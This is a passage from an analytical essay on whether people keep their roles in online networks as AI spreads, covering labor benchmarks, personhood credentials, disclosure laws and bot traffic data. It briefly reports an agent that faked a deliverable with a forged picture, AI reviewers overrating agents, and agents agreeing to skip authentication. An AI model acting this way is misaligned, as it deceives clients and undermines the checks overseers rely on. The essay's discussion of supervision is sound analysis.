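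Institutions adopt new technology slowly, for reasons that a better model doesn't remove. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks are clear. Doctors answer for their mistakes under malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation, and malpractice law doesn't change with each new model. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That figure is too old to show how doctors use AI now.

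On this view, people keep some roles in information networks because nobody has arranged for a machine to hold them. Software may read a scan better than a radiologist, but a hospital still needs someone who can sign the report and be sued over it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. According to Prospect magazine, the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, though one rich hospital can't represent the whole profession.

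Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe much office work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". A software engineer decides what to build, writes the code and gets the result into use. AI shrinks the middle layer, but they argue that greater capability alone will not automate the outer two. They also think jobs will change, with a growing share of every job spent controlling AI, just as factory workers moved from making things by hand to minding machines.

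They chose software as a test because AI is especially capable there and few regulations limit its use. They find that companies often blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway. Snap's chief executive cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April 2026, but an activist investor had just demanded savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they had introduced. New York State requires companies that announce mass layoffs to declare whether AI contributed. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

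These numbers are good evidence against a wave of AI layoffs up to the middle of 2026, but weaker evidence that people are keeping their place. Companies fill in the New York form themselves and may prefer not to tick the box. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research finding that AI reduces employment more through slower hiring than through dismissals. So a profession could shrink for years without appearing in any count of layoffs.

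Their position has shifted slightly as AI has improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference of AI researchers that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, while people and organisations limit the pace of social change. They also report that AI agents failed at open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These are first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

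*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it does not follow that AI will go on behaving like a normal technology such as electricity. The objection is fair, and it matters more here than in a debate about sudden takeovers because Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is slow by definition. Slow institutions give people time to respond, but people may not use it, and the process may not stop.

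### The argument from demand

Another argument for people staying is that somebody has to pay for a network's electricity, computing and repairs, and people pay because they want something in return. A network therefore keeps human principals and beneficiaries even if no person ever reads a message on it.

When a shoe shop's stock program detects that boots are running low, it might order more from a wholesaler's program, which books a lorry through a haulier's program. No person reads these messages, but the exchange takes place because customers want boots and the shop's owner wants a profit, and the orders stop if customers stop buying. Even the agents on Moltbook have human owners.

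The argument from demand doesn't depend on AI's limitations. The stock program could become far better at its job than any human buyer, and it would still be ordering boots for people to wear. The argument therefore doesn't need revising with every new model release, unlike sceptical arguments based on the weaknesses of current models.

However, this argument protects only some of the roles people hold. Machines could be the sources, carriers and audience of every message, and the argument would still hold as long as someone paid and someone gained, even if a single owner did both. People can also pay without deciding anything. Workplace pension savers, for example, fund share purchases they never hear about, made by programs they couldn't name.

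Payment can also continue when nobody wants the result any more. A foundation with a large endowment could go on buying computing time long after its founder's death. Automated companies that trade only with one another would still have shareholders, who could claim the profits or close the business. The companies would have no human owners only if they owned one another in a circle, and many countries restrict a subsidiary's right to hold shares in its parent. If the law recognised an AI system as a person, that system could itself be the customer, so humans are sure to remain the principals only as long as property and company law protects that role.

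### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The prediction of slow change can be compared with how agents perform on paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests them on real freelance projects, and *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes the test in detail. The index contains 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare this work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

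In October 2025, the best agent had a rate of 2.5%. A later agent reached 4.17%, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about sixteen times the best rate thirteen months earlier.

Some of the rise came from better working arrangements. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending faulty work back. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to 150 dollars per project, while its rivals had 50. It completed only 218 of the projects because American export controls interrupted the test, but its rate would still be 14.6% if it had failed all the others. The trend matters just as much for freelancers, because a client who buys a finished drawing doesn't care whether the model or the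 arrangement around it made the work better.

The index does not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because it measures capability and their claim is about diffusion. A person still decides what to order before the agent starts and judges the result, so the agent does only the work in between. But the index covers whole commissions, in fields from music to engineering drawings, which does count against the idea that a model needs many years to become a useful product. If clients begin to buy this work from agents, people will remain in the market as customers but not as suppliers.

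The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In the follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. The newest models do well on freelance work but fall short on Epoch's tasks, perhaps because a freelance brief comes with the necessary files, while Epoch's tasks require a worker to gather the context first.

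### Whether a principal who cannot follow an agent is in charge

People can stay on as supervisors only if they can tell good work from bad, which can be difficult. In one Remote Labor Index project, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to build a three-dimensional model and handed in a forged picture of it. Reviewers could detect the forgery only by opening the model and examining its geometry, so a client who looked only at the picture might well have paid for the work.

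The Center for AI Safety, which helped to develop the index, also tried to replace the human reviewers with AI. As 新智元 reports, the AI reviewers ranked the agents in roughly the right order but rated GPT-5.5's success at nearly three times its true level and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times. To judge a project, a reviewer has to open it in the right professional software and use it as a client would, which is hard for the same reasons the project itself is. People therefore still have to do the checking for now. The people best able to inspect a three-dimensional model are those who build them for a living, and the agents are competing with them for that income. If modellers leave the trade, clients will also lose the people best able to check the agents' work.

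A principal can stay in charge of an agent without understanding the agent's work. Patients can't follow what a surgeon does, and shareholders rarely know why a manager chose one supplier over another. They rely on outcomes they can judge, on someone who is liable for mistakes, and on the chance to go elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor want to control AI by similar means. They argue in their *Guide* that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right values, and that doing so doesn't seem especially hard.

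The owner of the shoe shop, for example, may have no idea why the stock program picks a particular haulier, but knows whether the boots arrived and what they cost. The owner has real control because they can judge these results and switch to another program next month. But if the program also chooses the range, sets the prices and writes the only reports on its own performance, and nobody in the trade remembers how to buy boots without it, the owner can stop paying for it only by closing the shop. A principal is in charge as long as they can practically check the results and replace the agent without giving up the business. Once either condition fails, the owner still receives the profit but has little influence on any decision.

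### What would change each side's mind

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. Theahura sees no task as safe, since a company can pay people to let it record them at work and train the next model on the recordings. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that they had an obstacle other than capability in mind. A model trained on recordings of a manager may learn how the manager chooses, but it still can't be held answerable in court. Evidence about ability alone is therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

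Narayanan and Kapoor predict in their *Guide* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did outperform them at forecasting, people would have less reason to keep decisions for themselves, and they would have less protection from its influence if it became that persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Farrell and colleagues would have to abandon their view if AI systems began to set themselves new goals and revise their picture of the world without a human asking them to. A network that kept running when no person paid for it or profited from it would refute the argument from demand.

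Displacement would seem less likely if AI agents could successfully complete nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index and companies still kept hiring people to make decisions and check work. The argument from competition would also be weaker if firms with human buyers and managers stayed competitive for years against fully automated rivals.

An experiment on supervision could change minds on either side of the debate. Companies could plant faults in their agents' work, such as a forged picture or an invoice for goods that never arrived, and count how many their human supervisors catch. If supervisors caught most of the faults at a reasonable cost, people could remain in charge even of work that machines did entirely. If they caught few, their approval would mean little, even if they were formally in charge.

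## The view that human membership can be protected by rules and design

A third view is that people can lose their place in information networks, but whether they do depends on the systems they build and the laws they pass. Its supporters accept that companies and states have reasons to replace people, and don't trust slow institutions or paying customers to prevent it. Some want spaces reserved for people, or a way for people to prove that they are human. Others would change the laws and access prices that determine what machines can do. Still others would let AI in and use it to represent more people than could otherwise take part.

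### Retreat to private groups

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, published "The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet" in his newsletter in May 2019. The name comes from Liu Cixin's novels, in which the universe seems empty because every civilisation hides from the others. Strickler thought people were hiding online for a similar reason, moving to newsletters, group chats and invite-only message boards because public platforms had become a contest for money and political power. Five days later, according to Metalabel, the writer Venkatesh Rao extended the idea and called such places the "cozyweb".

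In Strickler's 2019 essay, the danger came mostly from other people. He has since revisited it to include AI, which he thinks now helps people who use public platforms to gain influence. He writes that "everything public feels like an ad" while everything private feels real.

A private group protects human membership because its members know one another. Someone who joins a chat of fifteen colleagues usually knows the person who invited them, and a spammer gains little by deceiving fifteen people. The members continue to read and write for one another, and they decide who joins. A member can still paste in a chatbot's answer, but the others know who posted it and can hold that person responsible.

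The public loses what these people would have shared openly. An engineer who explains a fault in a group chat helps a dozen colleagues, but the same explanation on an open forum could help strangers for years. Strickler worried in 2019 that extreme voices would fill the spaces others had left. Privacy also serves the powerful. Strickler borrows the term "hidden transcript" from the political scientist James C. Scott, who used it for what subordinate people say when the powerful can't hear them. But in one of Strickler's examples, a war planned in a Signal chat, the powerful were hiding their conversation from the public.

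Rao now considers the dark forest too hopeful because it assumes that the hidden groups still belong to one connected world. He thinks they are becoming "causally disconnected", so that what happens in one no longer affects the others. If he is right, the groups resemble Polanyi's scientists in separate rooms. Each may flourish for a while, but its discoveries and corrections would not reach the others.

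Neither writer has measured how many people have withdrawn. A critical essay on wrecka.ge traces the idea mostly to technology insiders and associates it with people whose living depended on their online persona. Their anxiety was real, but people who use the internet for everyday tasks, such as selling a pram, may not share it.

### Public sites for people

Some public sites try to stay open to everyone except machines. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Its moderators found that the answers looked good, were often wrong and took seconds to produce. In 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts only because they suspected AI had written them, since they might be punishing innocent users, and many moderators went on strike.

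Excluding machine-written posts also did not keep people reading the site. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. Programmers could now ask the chatbot in private, where nobody else could read the answers.

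In March 2026, the programmer Mihir Maroju opened Your AI Slop Bores Me, a site where a visitor types a prompt and another visitor, chosen at random, answers it or draws a picture while pretending to be an AI system. The answerer has 75 seconds, or 150 if the person asking pays extra for "thinking mode". Answering earns credits for asking. That month, about 16,000 people were using the site at once. They could have gotten much better answers elsewhere, so at least some people will choose a worse answer because a person gave it. But the site is also a joke, and because it requires no registration, nothing prevents an answerer from using a real chatbot.

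Reddit, a much larger forum, allows bots but wants users to recognise them. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the policy in March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted bots carry an "App" label. An account that behaves like an undeclared bot has to show that a person is behind it, for example with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the owner unlocks on a phone or computer. Earlier that month, Reddit's competitor Digg had shut down after failing to contain bots, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*.

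A passkey shows that somebody has the device, but not that they have only one account, and most Reddit users never face a check at all. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each and calculated that about 40 cents' worth could raise a planted post high enough for chatbots to quote it. Whether the seller uses software or underpaid workers, readers see twenty upvotes that look like independent judgments but aren't.

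### How a personhood credential works

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way to limit such accounts without making users give their names. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real and distinct person. An issuer must give each person at most one, and the holder's use of it must be untraceable, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

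A person first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government office or a private organisation. The issuer checks that the applicant is human and has not enrolled before. This check needs some link to the offline world, such as an in-person visit or a passport that required one to obtain. The issuer then gives the person a single credential, usually stored on a phone.

The holder can now use the credential with many services. In one common design, the phone generates a secret number, *s*, and the issuer adds its hash, H(*s*), to a list of valid credentials. The hash function H scrambles its input in a way that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. To join a forum, *f*, the phone computes a pseudonym, H(*s*, *f*), and sends it with a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that the sender has a secret whose hash is on the list and that the pseudonym comes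 from the same secret, without revealing anything else.

The forum always gets the same pseudonym from the same holder, so it can refuse a second account or keep out somebody it has banned. A dating site gets a different pseudonym from that holder. The two sites can't match the pseudonyms, and the issuer can't help them do it because it never learned *s*.

Adler and colleagues rely on their 2024 assessment that AI could not pass for a person offline or break the best cryptography. The cryptography is secure only while the mathematical problems behind it remain hard to solve, so an issuer must be able to replace its methods and reissue credentials.

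They also want several issuers, because a single one would have too much power, but this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts five issuers and allows one account per credential, one person can have five accounts. That is enough to fake a few supporters in an argument, but far too few for a botnet.

### Lending or selling the credential

Suppose a credential holder wants an AI agent to post on the forum for her. If the forum permits agents, she registers with her credential and discloses that the agent acts for her. This is the only account her credential allows. If the agent floods the forum with advertisements, the forum bans the account's pseudonym, and she can't use her credential to open another. The forum can therefore hold her responsible for her agent without learning who she is.

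Suppose instead that the forum is for people only. She proves that she is human, receives a badge and then gives the agent her password. The cryptography can't detect this, because the proof was true when she gave it. Adler and colleagues suggest that services look for signs of automation, such as activity at all hours. Detectors and imitators would then be competing again, which the credential was supposed to prevent, though each cheat would now have only a few accounts.

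A buyer can get around that limit by paying other people. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to machines, much as workers are already paid a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHA puzzles for bots. Buying ten thousand accounts would require ten thousand people to give up their own places, but a poor person who has never wanted to use the forum loses nothing they value by selling theirs.

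When accounts can be rented, personhood credentials protect rare decisions, where each person counts once, much better than they protect a constant stream of likes. If renting an account costs five dollars a month and it votes on 500 posts in that time, each vote costs one cent, half the price that Novaknown found on Reddit. In a town's yearly vote on its budget, the same five dollars would buy a single vote.

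Issuers can make credentials expire or ask holders to prove themselves again, which makes it harder to rent credentials out for long. But frequent checks annoy honest users and may require a face scan each time. Privacy also helps people who sell or rent out their credentials, because an issuer that can't trace a credential won't notice if someone uses it to register with fifty services in one afternoon.

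### What has been deployed

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises to check that the person has not enrolled before. Adler and colleagues put its sign-ups at 6 million in July 2024 and did not assess whether it met their definition. By April 2026 it had about 17.9 million sign-ups, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Sign-ups have grown rapidly but still amount to only about 0.2% of the world's population.

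Zoom, Docusign and Tinder have announced support for parts of the system, and Fortune (2026) quotes Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, as suggesting that some proof of being human may become inevitable. In October 2026, World made its app available in more than 150 countries. Users must still visit an Orb to be verified as human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

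Governments are building alternatives. British Columbia issues a credential that shows its holder is a person, and European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet built on a passport could support a personhood credential, but it starts from the holder's legal identity, so its privacy depends on how well the state keeps the credential separate from that identity.

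Privacy is also the main complaint against World, because nobody can replace an iris after a leak. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority stopped the company from paying people for iris scans, on the grounds that payment could undermine free consent. That May, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Even a system without biometrics may frighten people into silence if they don't believe it hides their names, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, and few users can check a zero-knowledge proof for themselves.

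Credentials could also displace the people they are meant to protect. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and a credential based on passports would shut them out of any service that required it. Refugees who lose their papers might lose their credentials too. Making the credential optional helps, but if readers come to distrust unverified accounts, the people behind those accounts could still post without influencing anyone.

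The issuer would gain power over all these people. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A private issuer could decide which services to support and what to charge. Biometric Update reported that World plans to charge apps a fee to prove that their users are human. The company will earn more as machines become harder to tell from people, and Altman's other company makes some of those machines. This is a good reason to want more than one issuer, though it doesn't mean that the product fails.

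### Duties to disclose machines

Disclosure laws make those who provide or use AI responsible for disclosing it, so that people don't have to prove they are human. The most extensive is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Its first paragraph requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems to tell people they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The second paragraph requires machine-readable marks on synthetic sound, images, video and text. The fourth requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake of a person, place or event, to say so.

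These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left Article 50 almost untouched, giving extra time only for machine-readable marks on systems already on the market before 2 August, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. That extension ended on 2 December 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, but the duties bind them whether or not they sign, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

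The exceptions show that the legislators wanted to protect the human role of curator, but they leave the role of source open to machines. AI text on matters of public interest needs a visible label unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish a machine-written report on the city council without telling readers, as long as an editor checks it and answers for it. The law doesn't say how carefully the editor has to read, so an editor who approves two hundred reports a day may meet the wording of the exception without protecting much.

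American law is narrower. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to deceive someone into thinking it is human in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, it has also required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might mistake them for humans.

Disclosure helps people decide whom to listen to, but it doesn't reserve any role for them. A network could comply fully by accurately labeling every account as AI, and still have no human members. Marking AI output also requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which a fraudster won't give. Adler and colleagues describe large numbers of automated accounts that repost only what real people have written. These accounts would produce no AI text to mark, but they would still determine which people seemed popular.

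### Laws against AI persons

Several American states have answered Harari's question about legal persons by denying AI that status. Idaho's 2022 law states that AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things. All three laws are in force. The inclusion of natural features in these lists suggests that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for rivers as for software.

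Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced by Representative Thaddeus Claggett in September 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" and bar them from owning property, managing a company or marrying. It would hold their owners and developers responsible for any harm. The House referred the bill to its technology committee, and it will lapse when the legislative session closes at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it.

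Of these measures, a ban on owning property does the most to keep people as beneficiaries, because AI systems couldn't keep what they earn. It is less certain that a state can enforce such a ban alone. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that software could already get most of the benefits of personhood through a limited liability company. A person founds the company, binds it by its operating agreement to do whatever the software decides, and then leaves it without members. The software doesn't need to be a legal person because the company is one. Lawyers dispute whether courts would accept a company without members, and a statute that denies personhood only to AI doesn't settle that question. Ohio's ban on AI managers comes closer to settling it, though a company from another state could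 still do business in Ohio.

### Charging machines to read

Payment could give human writers some leverage in a network where machines do much of the reading. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, but compliance is voluntary. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites and opened a private trial of "pay per crawl".

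A site owner in this trial can let a crawler in, block it or charge a fixed price per request. When a crawler requests a page that costs money, Cloudflare replies with the price and code 402, "Payment Required", which the designers of the web had reserved in the 1990s and hardly anyone had used. If the crawler's operator agrees, the crawler repeats its request with a header accepting the charge, and Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it on to the site owner. Crawlers sign their requests cryptographically, so that one company can't charge its requests to another. Publishers and platforms including Reddit also backed a standard called Really Simple Licensing, completed in December 2025, which lets site owners state their terms in machine-readable form but can't make crawlers obey them.

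The money goes to the site's owner, who may not have written anything. Novaknown notes that Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for access to posts, and the people who wrote them receive none of it. Charging also makes it harder to separate machines from the people they serve. An assistant that fetches a train timetable for a blind user looks much like a crawler that copies the site for training. If a site charges both, it raises the price of access for a human reader. If it lets assistants in free, companies will want their crawlers to pass as assistants.

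Still, charging AI companies to read human writing treats writers as suppliers, which free copying does not. The payments will support writers for as long as AI companies need new human writing and can't get it more cheaply elsewhere.

### Sending a delegate

The measures described so far try to keep people and machines apart, or at least to label them. People could also take part through machines. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, imagines people sending AI agents as "emissaries" into online spaces that are too fast and strange for humans. He thinks it will take hard work to ensure the agents remain emissaries and aren't swayed by their conversations with one another.

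*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a legal right for account holders to let an agent use their accounts. Under the paper's definition, the holder can withdraw permission at any time, the agent can do only what the holder could do, and the holder remains the party to the contract. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) also distinguishes owning an agent from delegating to it. For example, Alice might let her agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between two set times. The permission then expires, but she remains responsible for the agent.

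World's AgentKit offers a limited version of this protection. According to Unchained, a verified person links an agent to their World ID, and websites can then confirm that a unique human is behind it. A ticket seller could use this check to stop one person from sending a thousand agents, but the check doesn't show that the person knows what the agent is buying.

Longer chains are harder to check. Alice's agent may hire a second agent to find a hotel, which hires a third to compare prices. Each should receive fewer powers than the one before, but *AI Identity* (2026) found no deployed standard for checking this along the whole chain. Agents can also undermine the checks. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which agents with good cryptographic credentials occasionally agreed to skip authentication.

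A faithful delegate also has to know what its principal wants. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. Its answers matched theirs 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive for familiar survey questions, but a delegate is most useful when something new comes up, which the interview may not cover and the principal may not have an opinion on yet.

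### The Habermas Machine

AI can also mediate between people who speak for themselves. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rules are legitimate if people could agree to them in free and equal discussion.

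Small groups in Britain received a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member wrote an opinion in private. A language model then drafted many statements that might express the whole group's view. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions to select the most widely acceptable ones. The members ranked the selected statements and criticised the winner. The system then wrote new versions based on the criticism, and the members chose among them.

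The research involved 5,734 people. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges also rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the discussion. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority view. A virtual citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population produced similar results.

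The human mediators were ordinary participants, so 56% is a modest lead over amateurs and doesn't show how the machine would do against professionals. The system also didn't check facts, so if everyone in a group believed something false, it could write a summary that represented their views fairly but was wrong.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler et al., 2026) considers whether such systems could help combine mass participation with political equality and careful discussion, which has long been difficult. A human mediator can't read five thousand opinions closely. In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried a simpler tool at a larger scale. Nearly 8,000 residents cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 proposals for the area's future, and language models from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted and summarised the results. Residents wrote the proposals, and local officials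 still had to decide what to do with them.

### Whether a represented person is still a member

In the Habermas Machine, people are sources because they write the opinions and criticisms, and they also decide which statement wins. The machine is the curator. Because the members never talk to one another, they lose something Sahoo counts as part of participation. A member may learn that four strangers accept a compromise without hearing why any of them found it hard.

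A delegate can take over more of a person's part in a network. The law may treat Alice as the principal in everything her agent does, but that alone doesn't make her a member of the network. Similarly, a landlord whose agent runs a building for thirty years still owns it, though he may never have spoken to the tenants.

One way to tell whether Alice is a member of the network is to ask what would happen if she changed her mind. If her agent consults her on new questions and reports the arguments it has met, her new opinion soon reaches the network, and the network can change her opinion in return. She is then a member who uses an interpreter. If the agent works from an interview she gave two years ago, it speaks only for that record, and will go on defending her old opinion, perhaps very well, against people whose arguments she would now find convincing.

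## How much of the internet is already machine activity

People who claim that machines have taken over the internet usually cite one of four measures: requests to websites, the text published on them, accounts registered on platforms, or attention, meaning the time people spend reading, watching and listening. The results differ widely. Bots now make more than half of all requests for web pages, and about a quarter of pages contain text that AI wrote or edited. Estimates of the share of accounts that are fake or automated are much lower. People appear to be using the internet more than before, though they spend less of that time on websites other people write.

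### Requests for web pages

Browsers, crawlers and AI agents all load a web page by sending a request to the computer that stores it. Cloudflare sorts the requests it handles for its customers' websites into human and automated. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bots had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history". Bots accounted for 57.5% of traffic and humans for 42.5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Bots have now passed human traffic online,' Cloudflare boss laments*.

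This figure covers only requests for HTML, the code of a web page, according to the label on the live chart in Cloudflare's *Worldwide Overview*. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* notes that it leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games, email and total bandwidth. Someone who spends an evening watching films and messaging friends in an app may send no requests that count toward it.

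People still make most requests when requests of every kind are counted. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data, puts the bots' share at 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026. The provisional figure for September was 36.2%, but much of that rise came from a jump on 24 September that appeared in the United States, Germany and Singapore on the same day. The jump may have occurred because Cloudflare changed what it classifies as a bot.

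| What Cloudflare counts | Period | Bots' share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages | 2025, average | 56.5% |
| Requests for web pages | 2 December 2025 | 53% |
| Requests for web pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |
| Requests of every kind | July to September 2025 | 30.1% |
| Requests of every kind | July to September 2026 | 35.5% |

In June 2026 bots made 57.5% of requests for pages and 34.8% of all requests. The two shares differ so much because a person's browser also fetches a page's pictures, fonts and scripts, while a crawler often takes only the text. The figures are consistent with people's browsers making about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots did.

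Prince's claim of a historic first doesn't fit his company's earlier data. Cloudflare (2025) reported in its annual review that non-AI bots made half of all page requests at the start of 2025, seven percentage points more than people. Humans made 43.5% of page requests over that year, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, so bots of all kinds made the other 56.5%. Unless Cloudflare has since changed its classification, bots overtook people on this measure before 2025, and their share has barely changed. Their growing share of all requests, not just page requests, is better evidence that automation is increasing.

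Prince credited AI agents with the crossover, but TechnologyChecker found that AI crawlers, assistants and search tools together made only about a third of bot traffic in June 2026. In the third quarter, 48% of AI crawling requests were for training models, and less than 4% were to fetch a page in response to a user's request. Agents that work through an ordinary browser can be mistaken for people, so their real share is probably higher. Even so, much of the traffic Cloudflare counts is copying by programs that are barely members of any network.

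Another widely quoted figure comes from the security company Imperva, which reported that bots made up 51% of traffic in 2024 to the applications it defends. Those applications, such as login and checkout pages, attract more bots than most of the web does.

### Why requests are not a headcount

Page requests from a place are a poor measure of who is online there. Bots made 92.8% of page requests from Gibraltar and 72.4% of those from Ireland, according to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). TechnologyChecker notes that the places with the highest shares tend to be data-centre hubs, because bot requests come from wherever the servers are.

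A single agent can also send many requests. Prince said that a person shopping for a digital camera might visit five websites, while an agent doing the same job will often visit a thousand times as many (TechCrunch's *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*). Suppose people make 100 such purchases and delegate one to an agent. The 99 people who shop for themselves make 495 visits in total, and the agent makes 5,000. The agent then accounts for about 91% of the visits, even though people wanted all 100 cameras and shopped for 99 of them themselves.

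More generally, if people delegate a share *p* of their purchases and an agent visits *k* times as many sites as a person, the machines' share of visits is *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*). With *k* at 1,000, machines make half of all visits when people delegate just one purchase in a thousand. *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Prince expects automated traffic to reach a thousand times the human level by about 2031. On the same assumptions, that would happen if people delegated half their purchases. Prince doesn't expect human traffic to fall, and admits that all his predictions about this have been wrong so far.

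Request counts can also understate machine activity. A crawler may copy an article once, and a chatbot trained on it may then answer thousands of questions that people would otherwise have read the article to answer. Those answers add no requests to the site's log.

### How much text AI writes

Text is a better guide to whether people are losing their role as sources, but researchers have to infer who wrote it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

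Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web. The pages come from 71 snapshots taken since January 2019. From each snapshot, they drew about 20,000 web domains in six groups based on PageRank, a score that is high when many well-linked sites link to a domain. They then picked pages at random within each domain, kept those with at least 500 characters of text, and weighted the results to represent all such pages in the archive.

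AI detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text. To correct for this, Visokay and colleagues estimated the first error rate mainly from pages older than ChatGPT, which they assumed were almost entirely human-written, and the second from collections of text whose origin was known. The correction matters most where AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI pages and wrongly flags 3% of human ones. If it flags 24% of all pages, the true share is also about 24%, because the two errors nearly cancel out. If it flags 5%, the true share is only 2.3%.

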